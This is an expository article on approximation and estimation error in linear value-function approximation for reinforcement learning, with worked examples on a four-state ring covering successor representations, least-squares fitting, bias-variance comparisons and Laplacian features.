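# Estimation and approximation error in linear value-function approximation for reinforcement learning

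## Value functions, linear features and least squares

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting over many steps, where each choice affects later rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists uses including game playing, robotics, autonomous driving, power systems, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each situation. Large problems have too many situations to store a value for each, so the agent approximates the function, often with a weighted sum of a few descriptive numbers called features.

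A linear value estimate has two sources of error. The features may be too coarse to represent the true values with any choice of weights, which causes approximation error. The weights are also fitted to a finite, noisy sample, which causes estimation error. Richer features usually reduce approximation error but increase estimation error, so both matter when choosing features.

### States, rewards and the Bellman equation

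The environment has S states, numbered 1 to S. At each time step the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Under a fixed policy we can average over the actions, so prediction depends only on the transition matrix P, whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and the reward vector r, whose entry r(s) is the average reward in state s.

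The discount γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on,

V(s) = E( r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ), starting from s₀ = s.

If rewards are at most 1, values are at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This bound is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

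With S states, V is a vector of S numbers, and matrix notation gives a compact equation for it. The power Pᵗ contains the probabilities of getting from one state to another in exactly t steps, so Pᵗr lists the expected reward t steps after each possible start. Adding these up with their discounts gives

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

Every term after the first contains a factor γP. Taking that factor out leaves the original series behind it, a step that *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out in one line:

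V = r + γP(r + γPr + …) = r + γPV.

This is the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. It is a system of S linear equations in S unknowns, and moving γPV to the left-hand side solves it:

(I − γP)V = r, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix.

The inverse always exists, and Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. Each entry of Px is a weighted average of the entries of x, so no entry of γPx can exceed γ times the largest entry of x in absolute value. The difference x − γPx is therefore zero only if x is zero, and a square matrix that sends only zero to zero has an inverse. Because of the same averaging, V can also be computed without inverting a matrix, by starting from any guess v and repeatedly replacing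 it with r + γPv. Each replacement multiplies the largest absolute error by at most γ.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) work through an example on a five-by-five grid in which the agent moves north, south, east or west with equal probability and γ is 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. One special cell gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a cell on the bottom edge, where bumps are likely and the value is −1.3. The special cell's value is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward. The centre cell gives no reward, and its neighbours have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.75, and 0.9 times that is 0.675, which rounds to the listed value of 0.7.

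### The successor representation

The matrix Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹ equals the series I + γP + γ²P² + …, so its entry for the pair (s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with a visit after t steps weighted by γᵗ. Each row sums to 1/(1 − γ) because the agent is always in some state. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced this matrix as the successor representation. Dayan argued that what an agent learns about one state should carry over to another to the extent that the two have similar successors, and the rows of Ψ record those successors.

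The formula V = Ψr also separates the agent's movement, described by Ψ, from the rewards it receives, r. *Reward Bases*, a paper on learning with several types of reward, notes that if the rewards change but the movement does not, a single multiplication by the stored matrix Ψ gives the new values.

A ring of four states is small enough to show all of this by hand. A walker stands on one of the states 1, 2, 3 and 4, arranged in a circle so that 4 is next to 1, and at every step moves to either neighbour with probability 1/2. State 1 pays a reward of 1 at each time step the walker spends there, including the first, and the other states pay nothing. The discount is 0.9. The transition matrix and reward vector are

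| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

States 2 and 4 are mirror images, so they have the same value. The Bellman equation then reduces to three lines: V(1) = 1 + 0.9 V(2), V(3) = 0.9 V(2), and V(2) = 0.45 (V(1) + V(3)). Substituting the first two into the third gives V(2) = 0.45 + 0.81 V(2), hence V(2) = 0.45/0.19 = 2.368. The whole vector is

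V = (3.132, 2.368, 2.132, 2.368).

The value of state 2 should be 0.9 times the average of its neighbours' values. That average is (3.132 + 2.132)/2 = 2.632, and 0.9 × 2.632 = 2.369, which matches up to rounding. The four values should also add up to 10, and they do. Only state 1 gives a reward, so V is the first column of Ψ. Because the ring is symmetric, this column equals the first row, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

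State 3 is as far from the reward as the ring allows, but its value is still about two thirds that of state 1, because a walker with this discount goes round the ring often enough that its starting point loses most of its importance.

### Features and weights

An exact solution requires knowing P and r and solving for one unknown per state, neither of which is realistic in a large problem. Long and Han (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, say that a table with one entry per state is adequate for a moderate number of states, but not when the number is enormous or the states form a continuum. Besides the memory such a table would need, most of its entries would never be learned. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent with a camera, for which there are more possible images than atoms in the universe, so almost every state the agent meets will be new. A table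 contains nothing useful about a new state, so the agent has to generalize from the states it has already seen.

A feature assigns a number to every state, such as a robot's battery level or its distance from a wall. With k features, each state s has a feature vector φ(s) of k numbers. Stacking these vectors as rows gives the feature matrix Φ, which has one row for each of the S states and k columns. The prediction for state s is the weighted sum φ(s)ᵀw, where w is a vector of k weights, and Φw lists the predictions for all states. Usually k is far smaller than S, so changing one weight changes the predictions for many states together.

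A linear value function is linear in its weights w, but its features can be nonlinear functions of the state. Sutton and Barto give the example of balancing a pole, where a high angular velocity is bad if the pole is leaning far over and good if it is swinging back upright. No weighted sum of one feature for angle and another for velocity can express this. Adding a feature for combinations of the two solves the problem, and the prediction remains linear in w.

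At one extreme, one-hot features give each state its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. Φ is then the identity matrix and the weights are a table of values, so the prediction can match any V exactly, but a sample from one state doesn't help estimate the value of any other. At the other extreme, a single feature equals 1 in every state. The prediction is then one number for the whole environment, and every sample helps to estimate it. On the ring, one-hot features can reproduce all four values, while the constant feature gives even states 1 and 3 the same prediction.

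Most useful features lie between these two cases. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a walker moves at random along a line of 1,000 states until it falls off the left end for a reward of −1 or the right end for +1. They group the states into ten blocks of 100, with one feature per block. The true value function is almost a straight line, and the fitted one is a staircase of ten steps.

### Fitting the weights to observed returns

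The agent never observes V directly, but it can start in a state s, follow the policy, and add up the discounted rewards it collects. V(s) is by definition the expected value of this total, called the Monte Carlo return, so a single return is an unbiased but often noisy sample of V(s).

The ring shows how noisy a single run's return can be. After every second step, a walker that starts in state 1 is in either state 1 or state 3, with probability 1/2 each, independently of where it was two steps earlier. Its return is therefore 1 plus a sum of the terms 0.81, 0.81², 0.81³ and so on, each included independently with probability 1/2. The expected return is 1 + ½ × 0.81/0.19 = 3.132, the value found above by algebra, but a single run can return anything from 1 to 5.26.

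Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study the plainest version of the learning problem. The data are n pairs (sᵢ, yᵢ), in which sᵢ is a state drawn at random with equal probability for every state, and yᵢ is the return of one run from it. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average squared gap between predictions and returns,

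(1/n) Σᵢ (φ(sᵢ)ᵀw − yᵢ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the fitted weights in closed form,

ŵ = (Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)yᵢ,

provided that the sampled states determine all k weights. With one-hot features the formula reduces to a separate average for each state, of the returns that started there. A state absent from the sample makes the inverse fail, and its value remains unknown. With the constant feature, ŵ is the average of all n returns.

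Waiting for whole returns delays learning and adds noise. Temporal-difference methods avoid some of this delay and noise by bootstrapping, which replaces the later part of the return with the agent's current prediction. Least squares on Monte Carlo returns is the simpler case because it is ordinary regression, and its error can be split exactly into approximation error and estimation error.

### Projection onto the span of the features

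Suppose that data were unlimited. The noise in the returns would average out, and least squares would find the weights w⋆ that bring Φw as close as possible to V. "Close" needs a definition, because with fewer weights than states a better prediction in one state generally means a worse one in another. The definition takes the form of a weighting μ, a set of non-negative numbers μ(s) that add up to 1 and express how much an error in each state matters. The quantity to minimise is

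Σₛ μ(s) (V(s) − φ(s)ᵀw)².

The mean squared error between Φw and V, with states weighted by μ, equals the excess risk of Φw over V. It differs from the population risk, the expected squared error against random returns, only by the variance of those returns around V. Le Lan and colleagues weight all states equally in their main analysis, while Sutton and Barto mostly set μ(s) to the fraction of time the agent spends in s. The two choices agree on the ring because the walker spends a quarter of its time in each state.

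With three states, each value function is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per state. The predictions available from two features form a plane through the origin, called the span of the features, and V usually lies outside it. The best prediction is the orthogonal projection of V onto this plane, which is the point where the perpendicular from V meets it. Unequal state weights only require stretching each axis by the square root of μ(s) before projecting.

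In symbols, let D be the diagonal matrix with the weights μ(s) on its diagonal. Setting the derivative of the weighted error to zero gives ΦᵀD(V − Φw⋆) = 0: the part of V that the features miss is perpendicular to every feature. Solving for w⋆ and multiplying by Φ gives the projection,

Φw⋆ = ΠV, with Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD.

Only the sheet matters here. Two sets of features that span the same sheet have different weights and identical best predictions.

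For the constant feature, the projection is the weighted average of V. On the ring with equal weights, this is 2.5 in every state, and the remaining differences, (0.632, −0.132, −0.368, −0.132), sum to zero because they are perpendicular to the constant feature. With a weight of 0.7 on state 1 and 0.1 on each of the others, the best constant rises to 2.879, even though V and the feature are unchanged. The weighting also affects the 1,000-state walk. The walker spends more than three times as long in state 100 as in state 1, so the first step of the staircase is closer to the value of state 100.

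Sutton and Barto note that an agent usually learns a value function to find a better policy, and the value function with the lowest mean squared error is not necessarily the best one for that purpose. They still use squared error because no clearly better objective is known.

### Singular values and singular vectors

Multiplying every vector of length 1 by a matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the matrix's singular values, τ₁ ≥ τ₂ ≥ …, and their directions are its left singular vectors. The right singular vectors are the inputs that the matrix maps onto those axes. The successor representation maps reward vectors to value functions, so the longest axes correspond to the patterns of reward that accumulate most over time. Le Lan and colleagues use the left singular vectors with the k largest singular values as features.

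They also give a formula for the singular values on a ring of any size. For four states and γ = 0.9, the values are 10, 1, 1 and 0.526. If the reward is the same in every state, its discounted sum is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the reward. A reward of +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 3 contributes only at the start, because from the next step on the walker is equally likely to be in either state and the expected reward is zero. The same holds for states 2 and 4, which gives the second value of 1. If the reward alternates in sign around the ring, the sign flips at each step of the walk, and the discounted sum is 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 1/1.9, or 0.526.

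## The exact split of the excess risk

The left singular vectors of Ψ are one of many possible sets of features. To compare feature sets, we need to measure how far a fitted prediction is from V, and how much of that gap comes from the features rather than the sample.

### Population risk and empirical risk

Let G(s) be the random return of one run from state s, so that V(s) is its mean. A prediction v assigns a number v(s) to every state. Its population risk is its expected squared error on a fresh run,

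R(v) = Σₛ μ(s) E(v(s) − G(s))².

Computing the population risk requires the distribution of the returns, which the agent doesn't know. The agent can instead compute the empirical risk, which is the average squared error over the n observed pairs. The fitted weights ŵ minimise the empirical risk, and the best weights w⋆ minimise the population risk. ŵ varies with the sample, while w⋆ depends only on the features, V and the weighting μ.

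### The lowest possible risk

Even a perfect prediction has some risk, because returns are random. The error of v on a run from s is the sum of two parts:

v(s) − G(s) = (v(s) − V(s)) + (V(s) − G(s)).

Squaring this gives two squares and twice a product. In the product, the first factor is a constant for each state and the second has mean zero, so the product averages to zero. This leaves

R(v) = Σₛ μ(s)(v(s) − V(s))² + Σₛ μ(s) Var G(s).

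Only the first sum depends on v, and it is zero when v = V. The true value function therefore has the lowest risk of any prediction, and that risk is the average variance of the returns.

On the ring, the return from state 1 is 1 plus the terms 0.81, 0.81² and so on, each present with probability 1/2. A term of size a adds a²/4 to the variance, so the variance is ¼ × 0.6561/0.3439 = 0.477. State 3 has the same variance, and states 2 and 4 each have a variance of 0.589. With equal weights the average is 0.533, and even a table with the exact value of every state would have this risk.

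No choice of features or weights can lower this floor, which depends only on the environment and the policy. The excess risk R(v) − R(V) subtracts it, because otherwise a poor prediction in a less noisy environment could have a lower risk than a good one in a noisier environment. The excess risk equals the squared distance ‖v − V‖², where ‖x‖² is the weighted sum Σₛ μ(s)x(s)².

### Derivation of the split

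The fitted prediction is Φŵ. Adding and subtracting the best prediction Φw⋆ gives

Φŵ − V = Φ(ŵ − w⋆) + (Φw⋆ − V).

The last bracket is minus the misfit, ε = V − Φw⋆. Expanding the square gives

‖Φŵ − V‖² = ‖Φ(ŵ − w⋆)‖² + ‖Φw⋆ − V‖² − 2 Σₛ μ(s) φ(s)ᵀ(ŵ − w⋆) ε(s).

The vector ŵ − w⋆ is the same for every state, so it can move outside the final sum, which becomes

(ŵ − w⋆)ᵀ Σₛ μ(s) φ(s) ε(s).

The remaining sum is ΦᵀD(V − Φw⋆) written out state by state, and it is zero because the misfit is perpendicular to every feature. The cross term therefore vanishes, and

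R(Φŵ) − R(V) = ‖Φ(ŵ − w⋆)‖² + ‖Φw⋆ − V‖².

The first term on the right is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. The equation is Pythagoras's theorem for the triangle with corners V, Φw⋆ and Φŵ, which has a right angle at Φw⋆.

The derivation doesn't depend on how ŵ was chosen, so the identity holds for each dataset separately and for weights from any other fitting method. The derivation also doesn't assume that V is close to linear in the features. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) likewise points out that, in regression generally, the residual of the best linear fit is uncorrelated with the features by construction, whatever the true relationship.

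*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) points out that the noise in the returns satisfies a stronger condition than the misfit does. The noise G(s) − V(s) averages to zero when multiplied by any function of the state, but the misfit is guaranteed to do so only when multiplied by the features or their weighted sums. With the constant feature on the ring, for example, the misfit averages to zero, but its product with an indicator of state 1 averages 0.632/4 = 0.158. A new feature can use this correlation to reduce the approximation error, but no feature can reduce the noise.

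### One feature on the ring

For the constant feature with equal state weights, w⋆ = 2.5, and ŵ is the average of the observed returns. Suppose the returns in a small sample average 2.8. The errors in each state are then as follows.

| State | V | Error of 2.5 | Squared | Error of 2.8 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.132 | −0.632 | 0.399 | −0.332 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 2.368 | 0.132 | 0.017 | 0.432 | 0.186 |
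| 3 | 2.132 | 0.368 | 0.136 | 0.668 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 2.368 | 0.132 | 0.017 | 0.432 | 0.186 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0 | 0.1423 | 0.3 | 0.2323 |

The approximation error is 0.1423. The estimation error is (2.8 − 2.5)² = 0.09, and the two add up to 0.2323, the excess risk in the last column. The unlucky sample improves the prediction for state 1, but the added error in the other three states outweighs this gain. A larger sample would tend to bring ŵ closer to 2.5 and reduce the estimation error, but the approximation error would stay at 0.1423.

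### Conditions for the identity

A weaker version of the split holds by definition for any loss function and any class of predictions. The excess risk is the difference in risk between the fitted prediction and the best prediction in the class, plus the difference in risk between that best prediction and V. These two differences equal the squared distances in the formula only if the loss is squared error, the class is linear, and the same weighting defines both w⋆ and the evaluation.

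The distances add up exactly only when squared. In their general framework for reinforcement learning, Long and Han use the triangle inequality. It says that the distance from V to the fitted prediction is at most the distance from V to the best prediction plus the distance from the best prediction to the fitted one. On the ring, the actual distance is √0.2323 = 0.482, while the bound is 0.377 + 0.3 = 0.677.

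The class must be linear for the split to be exact. If the constant prediction on the ring may not exceed 2, for example, the best allowed value is 2, with an excess risk of 0.5² + 0.1423 = 0.3923. A fitted value of 1 has an excess risk of 1.5² + 0.1423 = 2.3923. The squared distance between the two predictions is 1, and adding it to the best allowed value's excess risk gives 1.3923, which is 1 less than the fitted value's excess risk. The cap stops the best allowed prediction from moving closer to V, so its misfit is no longer perpendicular to the direction from 2 to 1.

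The weighting matters for a similar reason. With a weight of 0.7 on state 1 and 0.1 on each of the others, the best constant was 2.879. If we use that value as w⋆ but still score with equal weights, the sum is 0.006 + 0.286 = 0.292 instead of 0.2323. This mismatch becomes important when the data come from another policy.

### Origins in statistical learning theory

*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with introducing the split in 1974. Their work founded statistical learning theory, which studies how well a function chosen on a finite sample performs on new data. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) presents learning as function estimation and considers two principles. Empirical risk minimisation picks the function with the smallest error on the sample. Structural risk minimisation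 uses a collection of function classes and also chooses how large a class to use.

In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), Bottou and Bousquet call the tradeoff between the two errors well known. They average both errors over the random choice of training set. Averaging changes only the estimation error because, as Bousquet notes in *Statistical Learning Theory*, the approximation error doesn't depend on the data.

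Le Lan and colleagues stated the split explicitly for state representations in 2022. Earlier work had analysed the approximation error of particular features, but Le Lan and colleagues described the effect of features on statistical error as relatively unknown. They gave the identity in squared distances for any weighting that is positive in every state, and then bounded the estimation error.

### Comparison with bias and variance

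The bias-variance decomposition, which Geman and co-authors brought to machine learning in 1992, looks much the same. It uses the average w̄ of the weights fitted to all the datasets of size n that the agent could have drawn. The bias (some authors call it the squared bias) is the squared distance from V to the average prediction Φw̄, and the variance is the average squared distance from Φŵ to Φw̄. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the two decompositions as qualitatively similar but not the same, while Brown and Ali found numerous sources that treat them as equivalent.

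For a linear class, the average excess risk has three parts, and the two decompositions group them differently. *Unbiased estimators for random design regression* (Dereziński, Warmuth and Hsu, 2019) gives a two-state example simple enough to calculate all three. A single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, the true value is 1 in both, and there is no noise. With the states weighted equally, w⋆ = (1 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 0.6. Fitting the weight to one randomly drawn state gives ŵ = 1 if the first is drawn and ŵ = 0.5 if the second is, so the average, w̄ = 0.75, differs from w⋆.

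| Part of the average excess risk | Size | Approximation–estimation | Bias–variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From V to Φw⋆ | 0.10000 | approximation error | bias |
| From Φw⋆ to Φw̄ | 0.05625 | estimation error | bias |
| Spread of Φŵ around Φw̄ | 0.15625 | estimation error | variance |

Brown and Ali call the middle part the estimation bias. It arises here because w⋆ and w̄ weight the two states differently. In w⋆, a weighted average of 1 and 0.5, the second state counts four times as much as the first because its squared feature is four times as large, whereas random sampling gives the two states equal weight in w̄. The fitted weight also varies from sample to sample even though the returns have no noise. Buja and colleagues attribute this variation to the combination of a misfit and randomly drawn inputs.

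Ordinary least squares can be biased for w⋆ when the states are random and the features leave a misfit, as the two-state example shows. In their discussion of linear models, Brown and Ali treat it as unbiased and conclude that the two decompositions agree numerically. Their conclusion holds if the misfit is zero, or if every sample contains the states in exactly the proportions μ. It also holds for the constant feature on the ring, where ŵ is a plain average of returns and its mean is exactly 2.5.

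*Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) states that when the inputs are random and the model is misspecified, the least-squares weights ŵ are biased for the best weights w⋆ but converge to them as the sample grows. Dereziński and colleagues measured the bias with five Gaussian inputs and a target that included cubic terms. They averaged the weights from many independent samples, which removes the variance, and the average still didn't converge to w⋆. The gap was smaller when each sample was larger.

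They also show that adding as many specially drawn points as there are features removes the bias. In the two-state example, this means drawing the single state with probability proportional to its squared feature, 1/5 and 4/5. The mean of ŵ is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is the optimal weight. However, a single fit can still be inaccurate. When the whole sample is drawn by this kind of rule, they show that for any sample size there are problems where the loss is at least twice the optimum with probability at least 0.25.

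For nonlinear classes, the estimation bias can be negative. An average of linear predictions is linear, so its error can't be lower than that of Φw⋆, but an average of decision trees may be a function that no single tree of the same size can represent. In Brown and Ali's experiment on synthetic data, the bias of regression trees fell to zero beyond depth 6 while the approximation error remained positive. A bias of zero therefore doesn't show that a model class can represent the target.

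### Optimisation error

So far ŵ has been the exact minimiser of the empirical risk. An iterative method such as gradient descent usually stops before reaching ŵ, at other weights w̃. Bottou and Bousquet add a third term for this, the optimisation error, which is the average of R(Φw̃) − R(Φŵ) over training sets. The average excess risk is then the sum of the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors.

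On a single dataset the optimisation error can have either sign. Suppose gradient descent on the ring starts from 0 and moves towards ŵ = 2.8. If it stops at 2.0, the squared distance to w⋆ is 0.25 instead of the 0.09 at ŵ, so the optimisation error is 0.16. If it stops at 2.7, the squared distance is 0.04 and the optimisation error is −0.05. Stopping at 2.7 helped because the sample average was too high, but the agent could not have known this from the empirical risk.

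How precisely to solve for the weights depends on whether data or computing time is scarce. Bottou and Bousquet argue that the algorithm can run until the optimisation error is negligible if data are scarce, but that a rough solution on more examples can be better than a precise solution on fewer if time is scarce. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each randomly drawn example, is among the worst methods for minimising the empirical risk but among the best for reaching a low population risk in a given time.

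With linear features and squared loss, computing ŵ in closed form avoids this term. Long and Han note the same for ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large weights.

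## Approximation error: what the features cannot represent

The approximation error doesn't depend on the sample, so we can study it without data. How small a designer can make it with k features depends on what they know about the environment, especially whether they know the reward. We weight all states equally below unless we state otherwise.

### The best features for an unknown reward

Suppose that the designer knows the transition matrix P, and therefore the successor representation Ψ, but has to fix k features before seeing the reward. Write f₁, f₂, … for the left singular vectors of Ψ and b₁, b₂, … for the right ones, so that Ψ maps bⱼ to τⱼfⱼ. All have length 1, and those within each set are perpendicular. Splitting the reward into its components along the right singular vectors gives

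V = Ψr = Σⱼ τⱼ (bⱼᵀr) fⱼ.

With f₁ to fₖ as features, the projection keeps the first k terms of this sum and the misfit consists of the rest. The terms are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up and the approximation error is

(1/S) Σ τⱼ² (bⱼᵀr)², summed over j > k.

If the reward vector has length 1, the squares (bⱼᵀr)² add up to 1, so the error is largest when the reward lies entirely along the discarded direction with the largest singular value. In that case r = bₖ₊₁ and the error is τ²ₖ₊₁/S. For an average case, let the rewards in the S states be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Such a reward has the same variance in every direction, so each (bⱼᵀr)² averages 1 and the expected error is the sum of the discarded τⱼ² divided by S. On the four-state ring, whose singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 0.526, keeping one feature gives a worst-case error of 1/4 for rewards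 of length 1 and an average error of (1 + 1 + 0.277)/4 = 0.569 for the random rewards.

No other k features do better on either criterion. For the worst case, take any k features and consider rewards that are linear combinations of b₁ to bₖ₊₁. Requiring the projection of V onto the span of the features to be zero imposes k linear equations on k + 1 coefficients, so some reward of length 1 satisfies them all. For this reward, the squared error equals the squared length of V, which is at least τ²ₖ₊₁ because the singular values for b₁ to bₖ₊₁ are all at least τₖ₊₁.

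For the random reward, the expected squared component of V along a unit vector u is Σⱼ τⱼ²(fⱼᵀu)². Summing this over k perpendicular unit vectors gives each τⱼ² a coefficient between 0 and 1, and the coefficients sum to k. The features capture the most when the coefficients are 1 for the k largest singular values and 0 for the others, as they are for f₁ to fₖ. *SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proves both kinds of optimality for the delayed part of the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice.

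### How fast the singular values fall

If P is symmetric, it has S perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues α. Each α is between −1 and 1, because each entry of Px is an average of entries of x. Ψ has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1/(1 − γα). These are positive, so they are also the singular values, and they lie between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ). The ring's smallest and largest singular values equal these limits, 0.526 and 10.

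The upper limit does not hold without symmetry. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that each of 100 states, including state 1, leads directly to state 1. Only state 1 gives a reward, which is 1. Then V is 10 in state 1 and 9 in every other state. The length of this vector is about 90, so τ₁ is at least 90.

The number of features needed depends on how quickly the singular values fall. On a ring of 400 states with γ = 0.99, the formula of Le Lan and colleagues gives 100 for the first singular value, 45 for the 21st and 3.3 for the 101st. Twenty features therefore leave a worst-case error of 45²/400, or about 5, for a reward of length 1. They found a similar gradual decline on a 20 × 20 grid. If every state leads to every state with equal probability, the second singular value is about 1, and a single constant feature reduces the worst-case error to 1/400. If every state leads only to itself, all 400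 singular values equal 100, V is 100r, and the value of one state does not help to predict the value of another.

In the fully connected case, however, all the remaining singular values are equal, so the worst-case error stays at 1/400 until there is one feature per state. A designer who knew the reward would need only two features, the reward vector and a constant, because the expected future return is the same from every state. Tang and colleagues describe a similar error for the advantage function. If the whole function is compressed, the error persists until there are |S|(|A| − 1) features, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. They avoid this error by computing the immediate reward term exactly and compressing only the delayed part.

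### A reward in a single state

Many tasks give a reward in one goal state only. If state i gives a reward of R and the others give nothing, then bⱼᵀr is R times the i-th entry of bⱼ, and the approximation error is

(R²/S) Σ τⱼ² bⱼ(i)², summed over j > k.

Le Lan and colleagues give the error as equal to the sum of the discarded τⱼ² times the sum of the discarded bⱼ(i)². The exact formula multiplies each discarded τⱼ² by its own bⱼ(i)² and then adds the products. Their expression includes all of these products plus other non-negative terms, so it is only an upper bound. For one feature on the ring, it gives 0.427, three times the true error of 0.1423.

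Replacing every discarded singular value with the largest, τₖ₊₁, gives a simpler bound. The squares bⱼ(i)² add up to at most 1, so the error is at most R²τ²ₖ₊₁/S. If every state may give a reward of up to R, the reward vector can be √S times as long, and the bound becomes R²τ²ₖ₊₁. Confining the reward to one state therefore lowers the bound by a factor of S. Le Lan and colleagues suggested a reduction by a factor of (S − k)/S, based on their looser expression.

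If the rewarded state is chosen uniformly at random, the expected error is R²/S² times the sum of the discarded τⱼ². A random reward vector of length R gives the same expected error, so the top singular vectors are also the best features when the goal's location is unknown.

### Proto-value functions

An agent rarely knows Ψ, but it can explore, for example by a random walk, and record which states follow one another. In *Proto-value Functions*, Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007) use this record to build a graph that links neighbouring states. Let W be the symmetric matrix of link weights and D_W the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The graph Laplacian is L = D_W − W, and for any function x on the states, xᵀLx sums, over all links, the link's weight times the squared difference in x across it. Eigenvectors of L with small eigenvalues therefore change little between neighbours. The smoothest is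 constant, with eigenvalue 0, and the next ones vary slowly across the whole graph. Mahadevan and Maggioni call the eigenvectors proto-value functions and use the k smoothest as features.

Their example of two rooms joined by one door shows why the graph matters. Two cells on opposite sides of the wall are close on the map, but their values can be far apart because the agent has to go through the door to travel between them. A smooth function of the map coordinates gives them similar values. The graph has no link through the wall, so a proto-value function can change sharply across it while remaining smooth along every path the agent can take.

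When P is symmetric and the link weights are the transition probabilities, the Laplacian L equals I − P. L and Ψ then have the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λ = 1 − α of L corresponds to a singular value τ = 1/(1 − γ + γλ) of Ψ. The smoothest eigenvectors have the smallest λ and therefore the largest τ, so they are the top singular vectors of Ψ, and the optimality results above apply to them. On the ring, λ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2.

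Petrik (2007), in *An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs*, argued that this link to the transition matrix explains the success of the method, and used P directly in place of the graph. If P has eigenvectors xⱼ of length 1 with eigenvalues αⱼ, and the reward is r = Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ, then

V = Σⱼ dⱼxⱼ, with dⱼ = cⱼ/(1 − γαⱼ).

The length of the misfit is at most the sum of |dⱼ| over the eigenvectors left out, so a designer who knows the reward should keep the eigenvectors with the largest |dⱼ|. The proto-value function method in effect keeps those with the largest αⱼ instead, which minimises this bound if all the cⱼ are equal.

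On the ring with its reward in state 1, the constant eigenvector has d = 5, the pattern that contrasts states 1 and 3 has d = 0.707, and the alternating pattern has d = 0.263. The pattern that contrasts states 2 and 4 has d = 0 because V is the same in both states, so it is useless for this reward even though its singular value is larger than that of the alternating pattern. Petrik tested a more extreme case on a grid of two 10 × 10 rooms, with a reward perpendicular to the 190 smoothest eigenvectors. V is then perpendicular to them too, so these features cannot represent any part of it.

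Smooth rewards avoid this failure. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) analyses an agent that replaces the reward with its projection onto the k smoothest eigenvectors, then finds the best policy for the projected reward. The optimal values for the two rewards differ in any state by at most ‖r‖_G/((1 − γ)√λₖ₊₁). The term ‖r‖_G measures how much the reward varies between neighbouring states, and its square is half the sum of P(s, s′)(r(s) − r(s′))² over all pairs of states. The bound is useful for identifying which rewards are easy to approximate, but it can greatly overstate the error. The ring has only one policy, so V is its optimal value function, and ‖r‖_G is 1. With the constant feature, the bound is 1/(0.1 × 1) = 10, while the largest actual error is 0.632.

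### Dynamics that are not symmetric

Symmetry requires the agent to be as likely to move from s to s′ as from s′ to s. A one-way door breaks this condition, and so does almost any policy that heads towards a goal. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues, 2026) drops the condition and bounds the error for general dynamics.

They use the average-reward setting, which has no discount. Let r̄ be the reward minus its long-run average. The value function v then measures how much more than the average an agent collects in total by starting in a given state, and it solves v = r̄ + Pv. Adding a constant to v leaves this equation true, so they fix the constant by requiring v to average zero under the stationary distribution, the long-run fraction of time spent in each state. With these fractions as the weights μ, on the diagonal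 of D, their Laplacian is

L = I − ½(P + D⁻¹PᵀD).

The matrix D⁻¹PᵀD describes the same process run backwards in time. Averaging it with P restores the symmetry that the eigenvector argument needs. If 0 = λ₁ < λ₂ ≤ … are the eigenvalues of L and vₖ is the projection of v onto the first k eigenvectors, then

‖v − vₖ‖² ≤ ‖r̄‖²/(λ₂λₖ₊₁).

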